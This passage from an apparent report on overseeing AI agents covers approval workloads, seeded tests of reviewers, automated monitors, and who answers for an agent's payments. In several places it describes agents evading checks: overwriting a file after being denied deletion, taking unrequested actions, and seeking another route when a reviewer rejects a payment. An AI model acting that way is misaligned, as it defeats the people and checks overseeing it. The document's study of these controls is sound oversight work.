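Written reasons can also become a formality when reviewers paste "checked, looks fine" into every box. Asking for a specific fact makes this harder. If the finance clerk has to type the last four digits of the account number on Harlow's invoice, and the software compares them with the proposed payment, she can't approve a payment to the old account without noticing the difference.

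Companies also have to decide how long an approval lasts. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, coding tools such as Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish between approving one action and giving permission for a session or longer. Longer permissions save time, but the reviewer is approving future actions she hasn't seen.

### When nobody answers

IMDA recommends denying an action by default if the reviewer is unreachable or no approval policy covers it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain. If unanswered requests were approved automatically after ten minutes, actions would go ahead unreviewed whenever the reviewer was too busy to respond in time.

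Denying a request is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A customer can usually wait until Monday for a refund, but an agent's request to block a stolen card on Saturday night needs an answer sooner. For urgent actions, the company needs a second reviewer on call, or a temporary step that the agent may take alone, such as freezing the card for an hour.

A denial should cover the result as well as the method. An agent denied permission to delete a file might overwrite it instead, and software that blocks only the deletion would allow this.

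### How many requests people can handle

Suppose a company has 40 agents that each take 30 actions an hour, or 1,200 in total. If a person spent three minutes reviewing each action, the company would need 60 reviewers. If it sent only 5% of the actions to people, there would be 60 reviews an hour, enough to occupy three reviewers full time.

Three people would not really be enough, because requests arrive unevenly and reviewers with no spare time can't clear a backlog. Four people would be busy three-quarters of the time, which would leave some room for breaks and difficult cases. If the company employs only one person, she has a minute per request, and the company has in effect decided that she will skim the requests.

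Sorting actions by severity and reversibility changes how many reviewers are needed. Dayos, for example, automates 60% of its IT tickets, requires an engineer's approval for 30%, and leaves 10% to people. If the 1,200 actions split the same way, 720 would go ahead without review, people would do 120 themselves, and the other 360 would need 18 reviewers to approve them. Dayos's percentages are for tickets, not actions, so this doesn't describe its own workload, but it shows how strict a 5% limit is.

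To cut reviews from 360 to 60, the company would have to make 300 more actions safe enough to go ahead without prior review. It might hold refunds for 24 hours so that a clerk can cancel them before the money leaves. Auditing 5% of the 720 automatic actions afterwards would add 36 reviews an hour, enough work for nearly two more people.

The company can also have reviewers spend more of their time on the most serious requests. If they spend one minute on each of 45 requests and nine minutes on each of the 15 most serious, the 60 requests still take 180 minutes in total, but the serious ones get three times as much time as before.

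Dayos's tiers also depend heavily on tickets being sorted correctly. People scored each type of ticket, but the agent reads each ticket and judges how urgent and complex it is. Access requests are in the automated tier and permission changes are in the tier the agent must not touch, yet granting access often means changing a permission. A sorting mistake could last until the next fortnightly audit. Dayos regards everything in the automated tier as reversible, but an employee may already have read a folder's contents by the time access is revoked.

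### Asking less often

Tencent reduces the number of requests by varying the permission with the type of action.

| What CodeBuddy wants to do | Approval | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read files or list folders | None | Not applicable |
| Edit files | Required | The current session |
| Run system commands | Required | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Make network requests | Required | Not stated |
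| Use external tools | Depends on rules that allow, ask or deny | New servers need an extra trust check |

Users and organisations can loosen these settings for a prototype or tighten them for a project with access to live systems. Permission to run a command can last longer than permission to edit a file, which is a little odd because a command can do far more damage. Tencent partly compensates by watching for suspicious changes. For example, CodeBuddy can ask again if a developer has approved a command that fetches a web page and the agent later adds an instruction to write a file. Tencent gives no figures for how many requests this saves or how many bad commands it catches.

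GovTech uses the sandboxes in its coding tools to cut approval requests. Agents can run some commands in these isolated environments without asking, which GovTech says reduces the mental load on the people who approve actions. It doesn't report how much requests fell.

A sandbox is often better than a checkpoint because it limits the damage whether or not anyone is paying attention. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as "high-maintenance", since somebody has to configure each new capability. Sandboxes also can't help much when an action is meant to affect the outside world, such as refunding a customer.

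Wu and colleagues suggest making mistakes recoverable by saving versions of files and other things the agent changes. In their survey, developers who watched an agent's output and interrupted when necessary reviewed approval requests less closely, which suggests that people already rely on being able to correct the agent later. Reviewing requests less closely is reasonable if they can interrupt in time.

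### What override rates and response times show

IMDA recommends auditing reviewers by measuring how quickly they respond and how often they reject or change an agent's actions (the override rate). It says a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but the rate may also be low because the agent performs well, as two invented cases show.

| Per 1,000 actions | Good agent, perfect reviewer | Poor agent, careless reviewer |
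|---|---|---|
| Faulty actions | 10 | 100 |
| Faults the reviewer catches | 10 | 10 |
| Faults the reviewer approves | 0 | 90 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |

A manager who sees only the last row can't tell these apart. Changes in the rate are hard to interpret for the same reason. If the rate falls from 3% to 1% after an update, the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped reading.

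IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. This could identify someone who approves everything, but if most of the team is careless, the outlier may be the only person reviewing properly.

A short response time may indicate fatigue or over-trust, according to IMDA. However, a long one doesn't show that the reviewer was careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, yet they took 3.5 times longer to respond. The paper suggests that the code spent more time in a queue and got less active attention.

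The agents' code may also have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. The paper found that the typical size of the changes stayed the same and that approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, but neither finding shows whether the agents' code improved. In practice, a company should measure how long a request is open on the reviewer's screen, not how long it waits. This measure is still imperfect, because an experienced clerk may correctly approve a familiar refund in five seconds, and another may leave the page open during lunch.

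### Planting faults

A seeded test places a known-bad request among real ones to see whether the reviewer catches it. If the company in the table planted 50 such requests, the perfect reviewer would reject all 50 and the careless one about five, even though their override rates were identical.

The result also helps estimate how often the agent is wrong. If a reviewer rejects 1% of real actions and catches a tenth of the planted faults, the agent's fault rate is about 1% divided by 0.1, or 10%. This assumes that planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones and that the reviewer rejects only faulty actions.

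A few tests are not enough to measure how often a reviewer catches faults. If she catches 10 out of 20 planted faults, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If she catches 50 out of 100, the range is about 40% to 60%. Planting two faulty requests an hour among 60 real ones would add about 3% to the work and produce 80 results in a 40-hour week.

When a company tests reviewers with planted faulty payments, the software must block any that a reviewer approves. The faults should resemble mistakes the agent makes, such as using an old bank account that passes every format check. An absurd request, such as a $1 million refund, would test only whether the reviewer is paying attention at all. Reviewers should know that the company runs these tests, but not when. If a reviewer misses a fault, the company should examine the review screen and the workload before blaming the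 reviewer.

Airports have long used seeded tests. In a method called threat image projection, software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener whether she spotted them. People tend to miss rare targets in this kind of work. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planted faults may therefore keep reviewers alert by making faults less rare. For the same reason, a company that plants them very often may measure a higher catch rate than its reviewers would achieve without them.

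The comparison with airports is imperfect because an X-ray image shows the weapon, while an approval request may omit the fact that makes an action wrong. The closest test with agents is Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Trained staff with clearer requests might do much better.

### Automated monitoring and agents that check agents

Automated monitoring can check every action, including those that no person reviews. IMDA suggests alerts for specific events, such as repeated failed attempts to use a tool, and statistical methods to detect unusual behaviour. Low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious alert should pause the agent until someone has investigated.

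Companies can also have one agent check another. Cyber Sierra, which sells compliance software, does this with an agent that fills in security questionnaires. A second model judges whether each answer addresses the question, matches the evidence and avoids invented claims, and automatic scores provide another check. The first agent may revise its answer, but the system stops it after three attempts if the answer still hasn't passed both checks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval by several agents for moderate stakes, and by several agents and a person for high stakes.

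Automated checks can be better than people at routine review. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check caught 89% of the dangerous commands, and the catch rate did not fall in long sessions. Anthropic was promoting the check, so independent tests would be useful. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that in other Anthropic tests, the check wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

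At those rates, if 12 of the company's 1,200 actions an hour are bad, the check stops about 10 of them, along with about five good ones. People then have 15 reviews an hour, or 45 minutes of work, instead of 60 reviews. But about two bad actions an hour, or 16 in an eight-hour day, go through without anyone seeing them. That may be acceptable for edits to a prototype but not for supplier payments. Anthropic says the check is not a replacement for careful human review of "high-stakes infrastructure".

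Even a monitor that misses nothing doesn't help much if people approve what it flags. In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. When a monitor rates an action as very likely to be dangerous, it may be better to block the action than to ask a person to approve it.

Approvals are also harder to interpret when agents check other agents' work. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines code reviews at a financial technology start-up. One engineer described having an agent read the code, checking its findings against real data, and then deciding. The author's own approvals did not include a stated human check of this kind. The platform recorded both as approvals. The engineer's method is better, but the paper points out that a person who checks an agent's findings may miss the same things the agent missed.

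If a monitoring agent misses a bad payment, somebody has to explain why the company relied on it, who chose its threshold, and who was supposed to read its alerts. Adding the monitor gives the company better protection, but a person still has to answer for both the monitor and the agent it checks.

### The case against human oversight

Some critics object to the whole approach. Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are generally unable to provide the oversight such policies require. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because a government can point to the human reviewer when somebody asks whether the system is safe. The same could happen with agents. A finance director who wouldn't let software pay suppliers unsupervised might allow it to do so with a clerk approving each payment, even if nobody has checked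 whether the clerk can spot a wrong one.

Passi and Singh make a similar argument about agents, saying that reviewers need to understand what an agent can do, see what it is doing, control it and intervene in time. In the systems they observed, builders concentrated on intervention, which is little use if reviewers can't tell when to intervene. Builders did this because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

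In one of their examples, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Tracing how they reached the answer would have meant reading as much text as a research paper. In another, an agent had to compare the movement of a group of flies with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the group, and by chance got a result close enough to pass. Only a review of its method exposed the mistake. Passi and Singh's own fieldwork is indirect evidence about a clerk who approves refunds, because the laboratory they studied examined agents' work after it was finished, and because a refund has a clearer right answer than most scientific analysis.

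Neither critique implies that companies should remove the reviewer. Passi and Singh say that people will always be necessary, but that deployers must give them time, training and authority to halt an agent or have it redo the work. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a separate position paper on the European Union's AI Act, criticises the law's assumptions about human judgement but also treats human oversight as a necessary safeguard.

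Defenders of human review mostly want fewer but better reviews. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that rules should require reviewers to show they can override a system, not just to be present. It also recommends that people regularly practise working without the system, as pilots practise flying without autopilot, so that they keep the skills they need to notice mistakes. A company that bought agents to save labour may be reluctant to pay staff to do the same work by hand.

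The defenders can also point out that imperfect review stops some harm. People asked to approve each action in Yan's experiment blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. Removing these reviewers would have been worse unless another check replaced them. The critics' best answer is that a company may relax its other controls because it trusts the reviewer. If a clerk catches half of the faulty payments, but the company trusts her enough to let the agent make three times as many payments, more faulty payments will go out than before.

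A company could settle much of this disagreement for itself with seeded tests. If its reviewers catch nearly all the planted faults, the critics' objection has little force there. If reviewers still miss most of the faults after the company has improved the review screen and reduced the workload, the company should make the action reversible, put a hard limit on it or stop the agent from taking it. If the company keeps the approval step anyway, it should not count it as a safeguard when deciding what else the agent may do.

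## Naming the person who answers for an agent

If seeded tests show that a company's clerks miss most wrong payments, somebody has to improve the approval step or stop the agent from paying suppliers, and explain that choice if a wrong payment gets through later. A clerk usually has no power to make that choice. The company therefore needs an accountable owner, a named person who must answer for what an agent or agent system does. All four main guidance documents call for human accountability, but they differ in how clearly they specify who should have it.

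### How precisely the guidance names anyone

| Issuer | Operative words | Who gets a duty | What the issuer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Government | Agencies "must" assign "human accountability for decisions" | "A human" | That person's rank and powers |
| IMDA | "Key responsibilities can include" | Decision makers, product teams, cyber security teams and users | Which of them answers for the whole system |
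| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | "Define legal accountability and risk ownership" in policies | Whoever the organisation's policy names | Who that should be |
| World Economic Forum | "Every agent deployment has named owners" for five decisions | Several owners with different titles | Who decides when owners disagree |

The Australian addendum, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced on 4 June, uses "must" for only some of its provisions. The line about outcomes from complex multi-agent systems is in a list of steps introduced by "This may include". The addendum doesn't expressly forbid an agency from naming one person for each agent and nobody for their combined result, though the agency would struggle to defend that because the duty covers decisions resulting from "systems". An agency could also name a junior analyst with no power over the software, who would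 count as "a human".

In IMDA's more detailed division of the work, leaders set the goals, the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the process for escalating problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents and teach people to use them. Security teams set baseline guardrails and attack the system to find its weaknesses, while users attend training, follow the rules and report faults. This division is sensible, but an organisation that follows it still has to decide who explains the $8,000 payment to Harlow's old account.

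The six cyber security agencies cover naming a responsible person in one line of a list on governance, although CISA (2026), one of the six, included "accountability gaps" among the new risks when it announced the guidance. The agencies are more specific about dividing duties among the AI agents, and suggest separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator".

The World Economic Forum is the most precise about who answers for an agent. It wants named owners for defining the agent's role, granting or expanding its authority, accepting the risk, supervising events with serious consequences, and approving material changes. A "deployment owner" remains accountable for the agent's outcomes, and the organisation has to name this person before it can finish the first part of the Forum's authorisation record. Once the agent is live, the organisation must also have an "accountable risk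 owner" and an "on-call operations owner".

Having three people with "owner" in their titles could still leave it unclear who answers for an agent. The deployment owner and the operations owner are both responsible for the live agent, and the Forum leaves each organisation to decide what happens when the operations owner and the risk owner can't agree. On the simplest reading, the deployment owner answers for the whole system. The operations owner works for her, and the risk owner can block her plans but doesn't run the system.

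### What an owner needs

Naming an owner for an agent doesn't help much if that person can't stop it. Before an agent goes live, the World Economic Forum expects the organisation to confirm that it can pause the agent, revoke its access and return to the old way of working without delay. Suppose an agent pays 40 invoices an hour, averaging $2,000 each. If the owner notices a fault but needs permission to stop the agent from an IT manager who takes 90 minutes to reply, the agent makes another 60 payments, worth $120,000. The owner should be able to switch the agent off herself, or IT staff should have a standing instruction to do it when she calls.

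The owner also has to feel able to pause the agent. Pausing it for what turns out to be a false alarm delays payments to suppliers, and if her manager criticises her for that, she will probably wait longer next time. She also needs some authority over money. If reviewers have only a minute for each request, she can't give them more time unless she can hire another reviewer or reduce the number of payments.

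The owner needs to know what the agent is doing. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to monitor agents' activities, decisions and interactions with other systems throughout a task. She can't read all the records this produces. A monthly report could give her the number of payments, how many have been found to be wrong so far, the share of planted faults that reviewers caught, and any changes to the agents or the vendor's component. When the figures look odd, the engineers have to answer her questions, even if they work in another department.

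If reading and following up reports takes four hours a month for each system, a manager who owns three systems spends 12 hours a month on them, but one who owns thirty would need 120. That is three-quarters of a 160-hour working month, and in practice this manager will sign reports without checking them. Many of an organisation's agents may also share one foundation model, as the World Economic Forum points out, so the owner of thirty systems could face thirty incidents on the same morning.

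The owner of an invoice system should know invoices well. The World Economic Forum warns that supervisors may be unable to evaluate a model's reasoning, which can be opaque even to experts. Choosing an engineer as owner would therefore only partly solve that problem. Someone from accounts payable knows what a correct payment looks like and can ask an engineer about the rest.

Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires that somebody question the owner and that she may face consequences. She might appear before the audit committee every quarter, and the committee might require changes, take the system away from her, or recommend discipline if she hid a failure. The consequences should reflect what she did with her powers. If the only likely consequence is dismissal after a public scandal, she has a reason to hide small failures.

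If the company can't give someone these things, it should name a more senior person who already has them. But someone as senior as a chief executive, despite having plenty of authority, has very little time to deal with invoices.

### An allocation for an invoice system

Suppose Harlow's customer rebuilds its payment system. Operations still runs the planning agent and finance still runs the execution agent, but a vendor now supplies the retrieval agent, which finds purchase orders and bank details. IT manages the connection to that agent.

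| Question | Person | Powers | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the use? | Finance director | Can refuse the system and sets its payment limits | Letting agents pay suppliers, and the limits |
| Who accepts the risk assessment? | Head of risk | Can block release or a higher limit | The quality of the assessment |
| Who owns the system? | Head of accounts payable | Can pause any agent, cut off the vendor and order changes | What all three agents do together |
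| Who reviews payments? | Two payments clerks | Can approve, reject or hold a payment | Making the checks their instructions require |
| Who maintains the system? | An engineering lead in IT | Can change or roll back the company's own agents | Testing changes and reporting them to the owner |
| Who deals with the vendor? | A contract manager in procurement | Can demand logs and notice of updates under the contract | Getting those terms and enforcing them |
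| Who takes over? | Deputy head of accounts payable | The owner's powers whenever she is away | Decisions made while in charge |

The hardest part is giving the head of accounts payable authority over people who don't report to her. The chief executive can sign a short mandate that lets her give instructions to operations and IT about this system only, so nobody has to change departments.

She owns the vendor's agent along with the others. She can't inspect its model, but she can test it, limit what it reads and stop using it, so she can fairly answer for the decision to keep it. The vendor answers to the company under the contract. If procurement didn't get access to the logs, she should tell the finance director before release that she can't explain the agent's mistakes. The finance director then has to decide whether to go ahead without that information.

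The person who answers for an agent should be able to tighten its limits alone, but should need the finance director and the head of risk to agree before loosening them. A manager with a backlog then couldn't raise the approval threshold without two other people knowing.

If the retrieval agent picks Harlow's old account again, the head of accounts payable has to find out why and tell the audit committee. She might report that the database held two accounts, that nobody had written a rule for choosing between them, and that the clerks' screen didn't show the account number on the invoice. The contract manager gets the vendor's logs, and the engineering lead explains the missing rule. The committee can then ask when she learned about duplicate accounts, and it should judge her more harshly if an engineer warned her in April than if the problem was new in June.

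An agent can keep running for years after the owner who understood it has changed jobs. In this allocation, the deputy takes over on the owner's last day without waiting for a new appointment. The outgoing owner hands over a list of the agents and their permissions, open incidents, recent changes, test results and the vendor's contacts. If nobody has accepted the role in writing within ten working days, the software withdraws the execution agent's permission to pay. The choice of ten days is arbitrary, but without a deadline the company has little reason to hurry.

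A new owner inherits decisions she didn't make. She owes the committee an explanation of them, as far as the records allow, but it would be unfair to blame her for a missing rule on her second day. After three months, she has had time to look for such problems, so being new is a much weaker excuse.

### How PwC Singapore divides the work

PwC Singapore built a three-agent system that drafts research and analysis sections for internal reports. The agents mostly work in sequence but can go back for more information or restructure the draft. In its case study for IMDA, the firm describes four groups with different duties.

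The "use case owner" confirms that the system serves a legitimate business need, answers for its responsible use, and makes sure people oversee it properly. The Technology Risk Management Team advises on risks, access rights and controls. The firm's AI Factory designs and maintains the agents. Subject specialists review each draft for accuracy and completeness and must approve it before anyone relies on it.

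Like the invoice allocation, this one has an owner, a risk function, a technical team and separate reviewers. But PwC's task is easier to oversee, because a draft does no harm until somebody uses it, and the reviewers are specialists who could have written the section themselves. A payments clerk has less time and may be unable to get the money back.

PwC's division of roles also suggests a way to decide who answers for a wrong figure in a report. If one specialist misses the error, she has to show that she checked the draft properly, but if thirty specialists miss the same kind of error, the use case owner has to explain why the review doesn't catch it. The case study doesn't cover that situation. It also omits the owner's rank, whether the owner can switch the system off, and who would succeed the owner, and PwC reports no error rates. The case study shows that a large firm separates these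 roles for one internal tool, but gives no evidence that the separation reduces mistakes.

### Why the reviewer and the owner should usually be different people

A clerk who approves an agent's payments sees them one at a time. She can reject a payment, but she can't change the agent's instructions, the number of requests or what appears on her screen. If the company also names her as the agent's owner, it makes her answer for things she can't change.

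Giving the owner the clerk's job causes different problems. A head of accounts payable who spends all day approving payments has no time to notice that wrong bank details have become more common since the vendor's last update. She would also be evaluating her own work. If she were one of the reviewers and they caught only 30% of planted faults, she would have a reason to blame the test. For similar reasons, finance departments already have one person enter a payment and another approve it.

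The owner shouldn't be completely separated from the reviewing. If she never reviews anything, she may not realise that a request takes four clicks to reject and one to approve. Reviewing for an afternoon every month would teach her a lot about the job. The World Economic Forum recommends rotating approvers to deal with fatigue, and the owner could take a turn, as long as someone else assesses her results.

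In a very small business, the same person may have to approve an agent's actions and answer for them. A shop owner who uses an agent to pay bills can still ask her accountant to check a sample of the payments every quarter, so that someone else can question what she approved.

### The risk of naming someone to blame

An organisation can complete the allocation table and still treat somebody unfairly. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described how blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on a human who had little control over it, even if nobody intends this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the institutions behind it.

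One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A light on the control panel indicated only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. The operators made mistakes, but the panel's designers had made those mistakes much more likely.

The payments clerk is in a similar position if her screen omits the account number on Harlow's invoice. The log records that she approved the payment at 10:42, but not that somebody decided in January to remove the invoice image so that the page would load faster. An investigator who starts with the log will find the clerk before the person who made that decision.

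An accountable owner can protect the clerk from this, because someone with more power now has to explain why the screen was designed that way. But the owner can become the crumple zone too, if the vendor updates its agent overnight without telling her and she has no logs and no way to turn the agent off. Before release, the company could write down what each named person can do to prevent a wrong payment. If the clerk's entry says only that she can reject the payment if she spots the error within a minute, nobody can reasonably hold her responsible for the whole system.

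### Gaps in responsibility and the problem of many hands

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can fairly take the blame for what a machine does if it learns while operating. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can know what it will do and control it. If the machine changes its own behaviour after release, neither may be able to predict or control it well enough. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

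Most business agents don't retrain themselves while in use, but they can still be unpredictable. The finance director couldn't have predicted that the retrieval agent would choose Harlow's old account in June, but she could have predicted that it would sometimes choose a wrong account, and could have limited the damage. Matthias's argument is therefore stronger against blaming her for that mistake than against holding her responsible for releasing the agent without a safeguard against such mistakes.

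The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. He observed that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. With Harlow's payment, someone left an old account in the database, someone else wrote no rule about duplicates, and a third person removed the invoice from the screen. If any one of them had acted differently, the money would have reached Harlow, so it would be odd to say that each is responsible for only a third of the loss.

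Thompson rejected the two easiest solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group. Blaming the person at the top ignores what they could have known, and when everybody is blamed, usually nobody in particular has to change anything. Naming the head of accounts payable as the owner differs from blaming the top because she isn't blamed for the others' faults. The engineer still has to explain the missing rule, and she has to make sure that he does.

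### A claimed proof that accountability is impossible

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove mathematically that no allocation can work once agents become autonomous enough. They treat responsibility for a type of outcome as a set of shares, one for each person or AI agent, and require the shares to meet four conditions:

- Nobody gets a share without having had a causal effect on the outcome.
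- Nobody's share exceeds the probability they could have given to the outcome, considering what they did and knew.
- At least one share is big enough to matter.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The proof applies to feedback loops that include at least one human and one AI agent. In a loop with three members, for example, a clerk rejects a payment, a planning agent revises the job, a retrieval agent sends new details, and the clerk sees the result.

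Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how far the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ (lambda) is the lowest such product among the AI agents in the loops. The paper derives an upper limit of 1 − Λ on each member's ability to foresee certain outcomes of the loop, so the limit falls as the agents become more autonomous.

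If a loop has *n* members and no member's share of the responsibility can exceed 1 − Λ, the shares can add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). They have to add up to 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. For three members, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each of the three can have at most 30% of the responsibility, which leaves 10% unassigned. People outside the loop can't take that 10%, because the proof concerns outcomes that only the loop's members affect.

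Tibebu and Shemtaga also assume that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of what a human would want and a policy of its own. They assume that the loop settles into one stable pattern and that the connections between its members don't change during the analysis. Finally, they assume that anyone who can affect an outcome has some ability to predict it, and vice versa.

The theorem does not cover many real systems. If the agents work in a line and a clerk approves or rejects the final result, there is no loop, and Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that accountability remains possible at any level of autonomy. Where there is a loop, the threshold is high. Because neither number can exceed 1, a product above 0.67 requires both to be above 0.67. Under the paper's definition, the agent would have to act outside what its supervisor would approve more than two-thirds of the time, and a company with a payment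 agent like that would switch it off. The paper also uses the same number for the weight of the agent's own policy in its choices. That weight could be high even in an agent that does what its supervisor wants, so it is hard to know how a company should measure the number.

None of the three worked examples crosses the threshold as first described. A hypothetical hospital system scores 0.175 against a threshold of 0.67, and a trading system scores 0.621. A system for drafting government policy has no loop. The trading system crosses the threshold only after Tibebu and Shemtaga increase its agents' autonomy. Their calculations on 3,000 randomly generated systems confirmed that the mathematics is consistent, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show that the model describes real organisations.

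The condition on foreseeability is also hard to accept. Suppose everyone knows that one payment in a thousand goes to the wrong account. Under this condition, three people who each gave that outcome a probability of 0.1% could have at most 0.3% of the responsibility between them, even if ordinary software with no autonomy made the payments. Yet people can be entirely responsible for an unlikely disaster if they knew the risk and ignored it. To show that full accountability is possible below the threshold, the paper has to assume that the members' chances of foreseeing an outcome add up to at least 1, which is false for rare mistakes like this one.

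Several parties can each owe a full explanation, so a duty to explain doesn't divide into shares that add up to 100%, as a bill does. For example, the head of accounts payable can owe the audit committee one explanation while the vendor owes the company another. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. Yet they still treat accountability as something to divide when they reply to critics that relaxing the 100% condition only moves the threshold. If half the responsibility may go unassigned, for example, the threshold for a three-member loop rises to about 0.83.

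The theorem is more persuasive against nominal owners. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that an organisation can always make the shares of responsibility add up by designating a human overseer, but that doing so violates the conditions on causation and foreseeability if the overseer had no effect on the outcome. Such an overseer resembles the people Elish describes, who are blamed for failures they had little control over. An owner who chose the agents' limits and can pause the loop affects what happens, even from outside it.

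The paper also usefully recommends designing systems to keep agents from adapting to a reviewer's responses within the same round of decisions. For example, when a clerk rejects a payment, the system could send it to a colleague instead of back to an agent that will look for another way to get it through.

### Answering without being at fault

The objections about gaps and crumple zones mostly concern blame, but a person can owe an explanation without being to blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci separate culpability from three duties: the duty to explain oneself to other people, the duty of officials to answer to the public, and the forward-looking duty to prevent harm. An organisation can close the gaps in these three duties for an agent's mistake even if nobody was culpable.

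Other industries already give people such duties. European aviation rules require an airline to appoint an "accountable manager" with the authority to ensure that the company funds its activities and carries them out properly. If a mechanic fits the wrong part, the accountable manager has to show regulators that the airline trained its mechanics, checked their work and corrected the problem. The role comes with control over money, which makes it a good model for owning an agent. Some financial regulators impose similar legal duties on senior managers, which a later section covers.

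The head of accounts payable owes an explanation for Harlow's payment, whatever the cause. Whether she is to blame depends on what she did. She may not be personally to blame if she tested the reviewers, fixed the screen and acted on warnings. But if she raised the payment limit even though she knew that the clerks caught only a tenth of planted faults, the failure is partly her fault.

People harmed by an agent may be dissatisfied if its owner explains what happened but faces no penalty. A tenant who loses a flat because of an agent's mistake may want more than an account of database errors, and the company should compensate the tenant whether or not it can find someone to punish. A board may also make the opposite mistake, ignoring the difference between explaining a failure and being to blame for it, and dismiss the owner to show that it has acted. The company can reduce this risk by agreeing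 in advance which failures would count against her, such as hiding an incident or leaving a known fault in place.

### Whether accountability makes people check more carefully

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had earlier found errors of omission and commission in a simulated flight task. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), they tested accountability as a remedy. They made some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and others for their response speed or their performance on a tracking task. A comparison group was not accountable for any of these. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have the same benefit.

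A company can easily hold someone accountable for the wrong thing. If a manager asks a clerk every Friday why she cleared only 250 requests a day, the clerk is accountable for speed, whatever her job description says about accuracy. The response times that IMDA recommends monitoring could have the same effect if a manager turned them into a productivity target.

The results for professionals were weaker. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, telling airline pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance in a flight simulator. But pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This feeling may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The instructions may also have had little effect because pilots already feel accountable.

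Adding a second person doesn't necessarily catch more errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation didn't flag and to follow its wrong directions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong directions, but not how often they missed events. A company that requires two clerks to approve each large payment should test whether the pair catches more faults than one clerk would, because each may assume that the other has checked.

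Lerner and Tetlock's review of the wider research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that accountability is most likely to make people think carefully and self-critically when they learn about it before forming an opinion and don't know what their audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how people reached their decisions. Under other conditions, people may say what the audience wants to hear or look for ways to defend a choice they have already made. A clerk who knows her manager wants invoices paid by Friday can please the manager by approving them. If she expects punishment for a wrong payment but none for a late one, she can protect herself by holding any that look slightly unusual.

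Judging reviewers on how they decide also makes statistical sense, because real faults are rare. Suppose two wrong payments reach each clerk in a month. A good clerk who catches 70% of faults has a 9% chance of missing both, and a poor clerk who catches 30% has a 9% chance of catching both. A manager who looks only at those payments could praise the wrong clerk. It would be fairer to check whether each clerk compared the account numbers, and how many planted faults each caught in tests.

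Later evidence does not settle how well this would work with AI agents. *Automation Bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), lists emphasising users' accountability as a possible remedy. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment had no clear effect, but it rewarded accurate results and didn't require anyone to explain their decisions. The flight experiments are more than 25 years old, and their participants watched instruments, while a clerk may be approving an action whose effects she can't see.

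These experiments also tested the people operating or checking a system, so they offer little direct evidence about owners. An owner who doesn't check payments herself can still reduce mistakes by changing the clerks' screen, their workload or the agent's permissions. If an audit committee wants her to do this, it should tell her in advance that it will ask what share of planted faults the clerks caught, and what she changed when that share was low.

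## Linking each action to a person: identity, delegation and logs

When the audit committee questions the head of accounts payable about a wrong payment, she has to explain which agent made it, who authorized that agent and what information it relied on. She can do this weeks later only if the company recorded those facts at the time.

Suppose Harlow sends another $8,000 invoice in September. In the rebuilt payment system, the finance director has authorised the planning agent to handle that week's invoices. The planning agent gets Harlow's bank details from the vendor's retrieval agent, then calls its sub-agent, the execution agent, which sends the money. The table shows each stage of the payment, from registration to audit.

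| Step | What the company should record | What breaks the chain |
|---|---|---|
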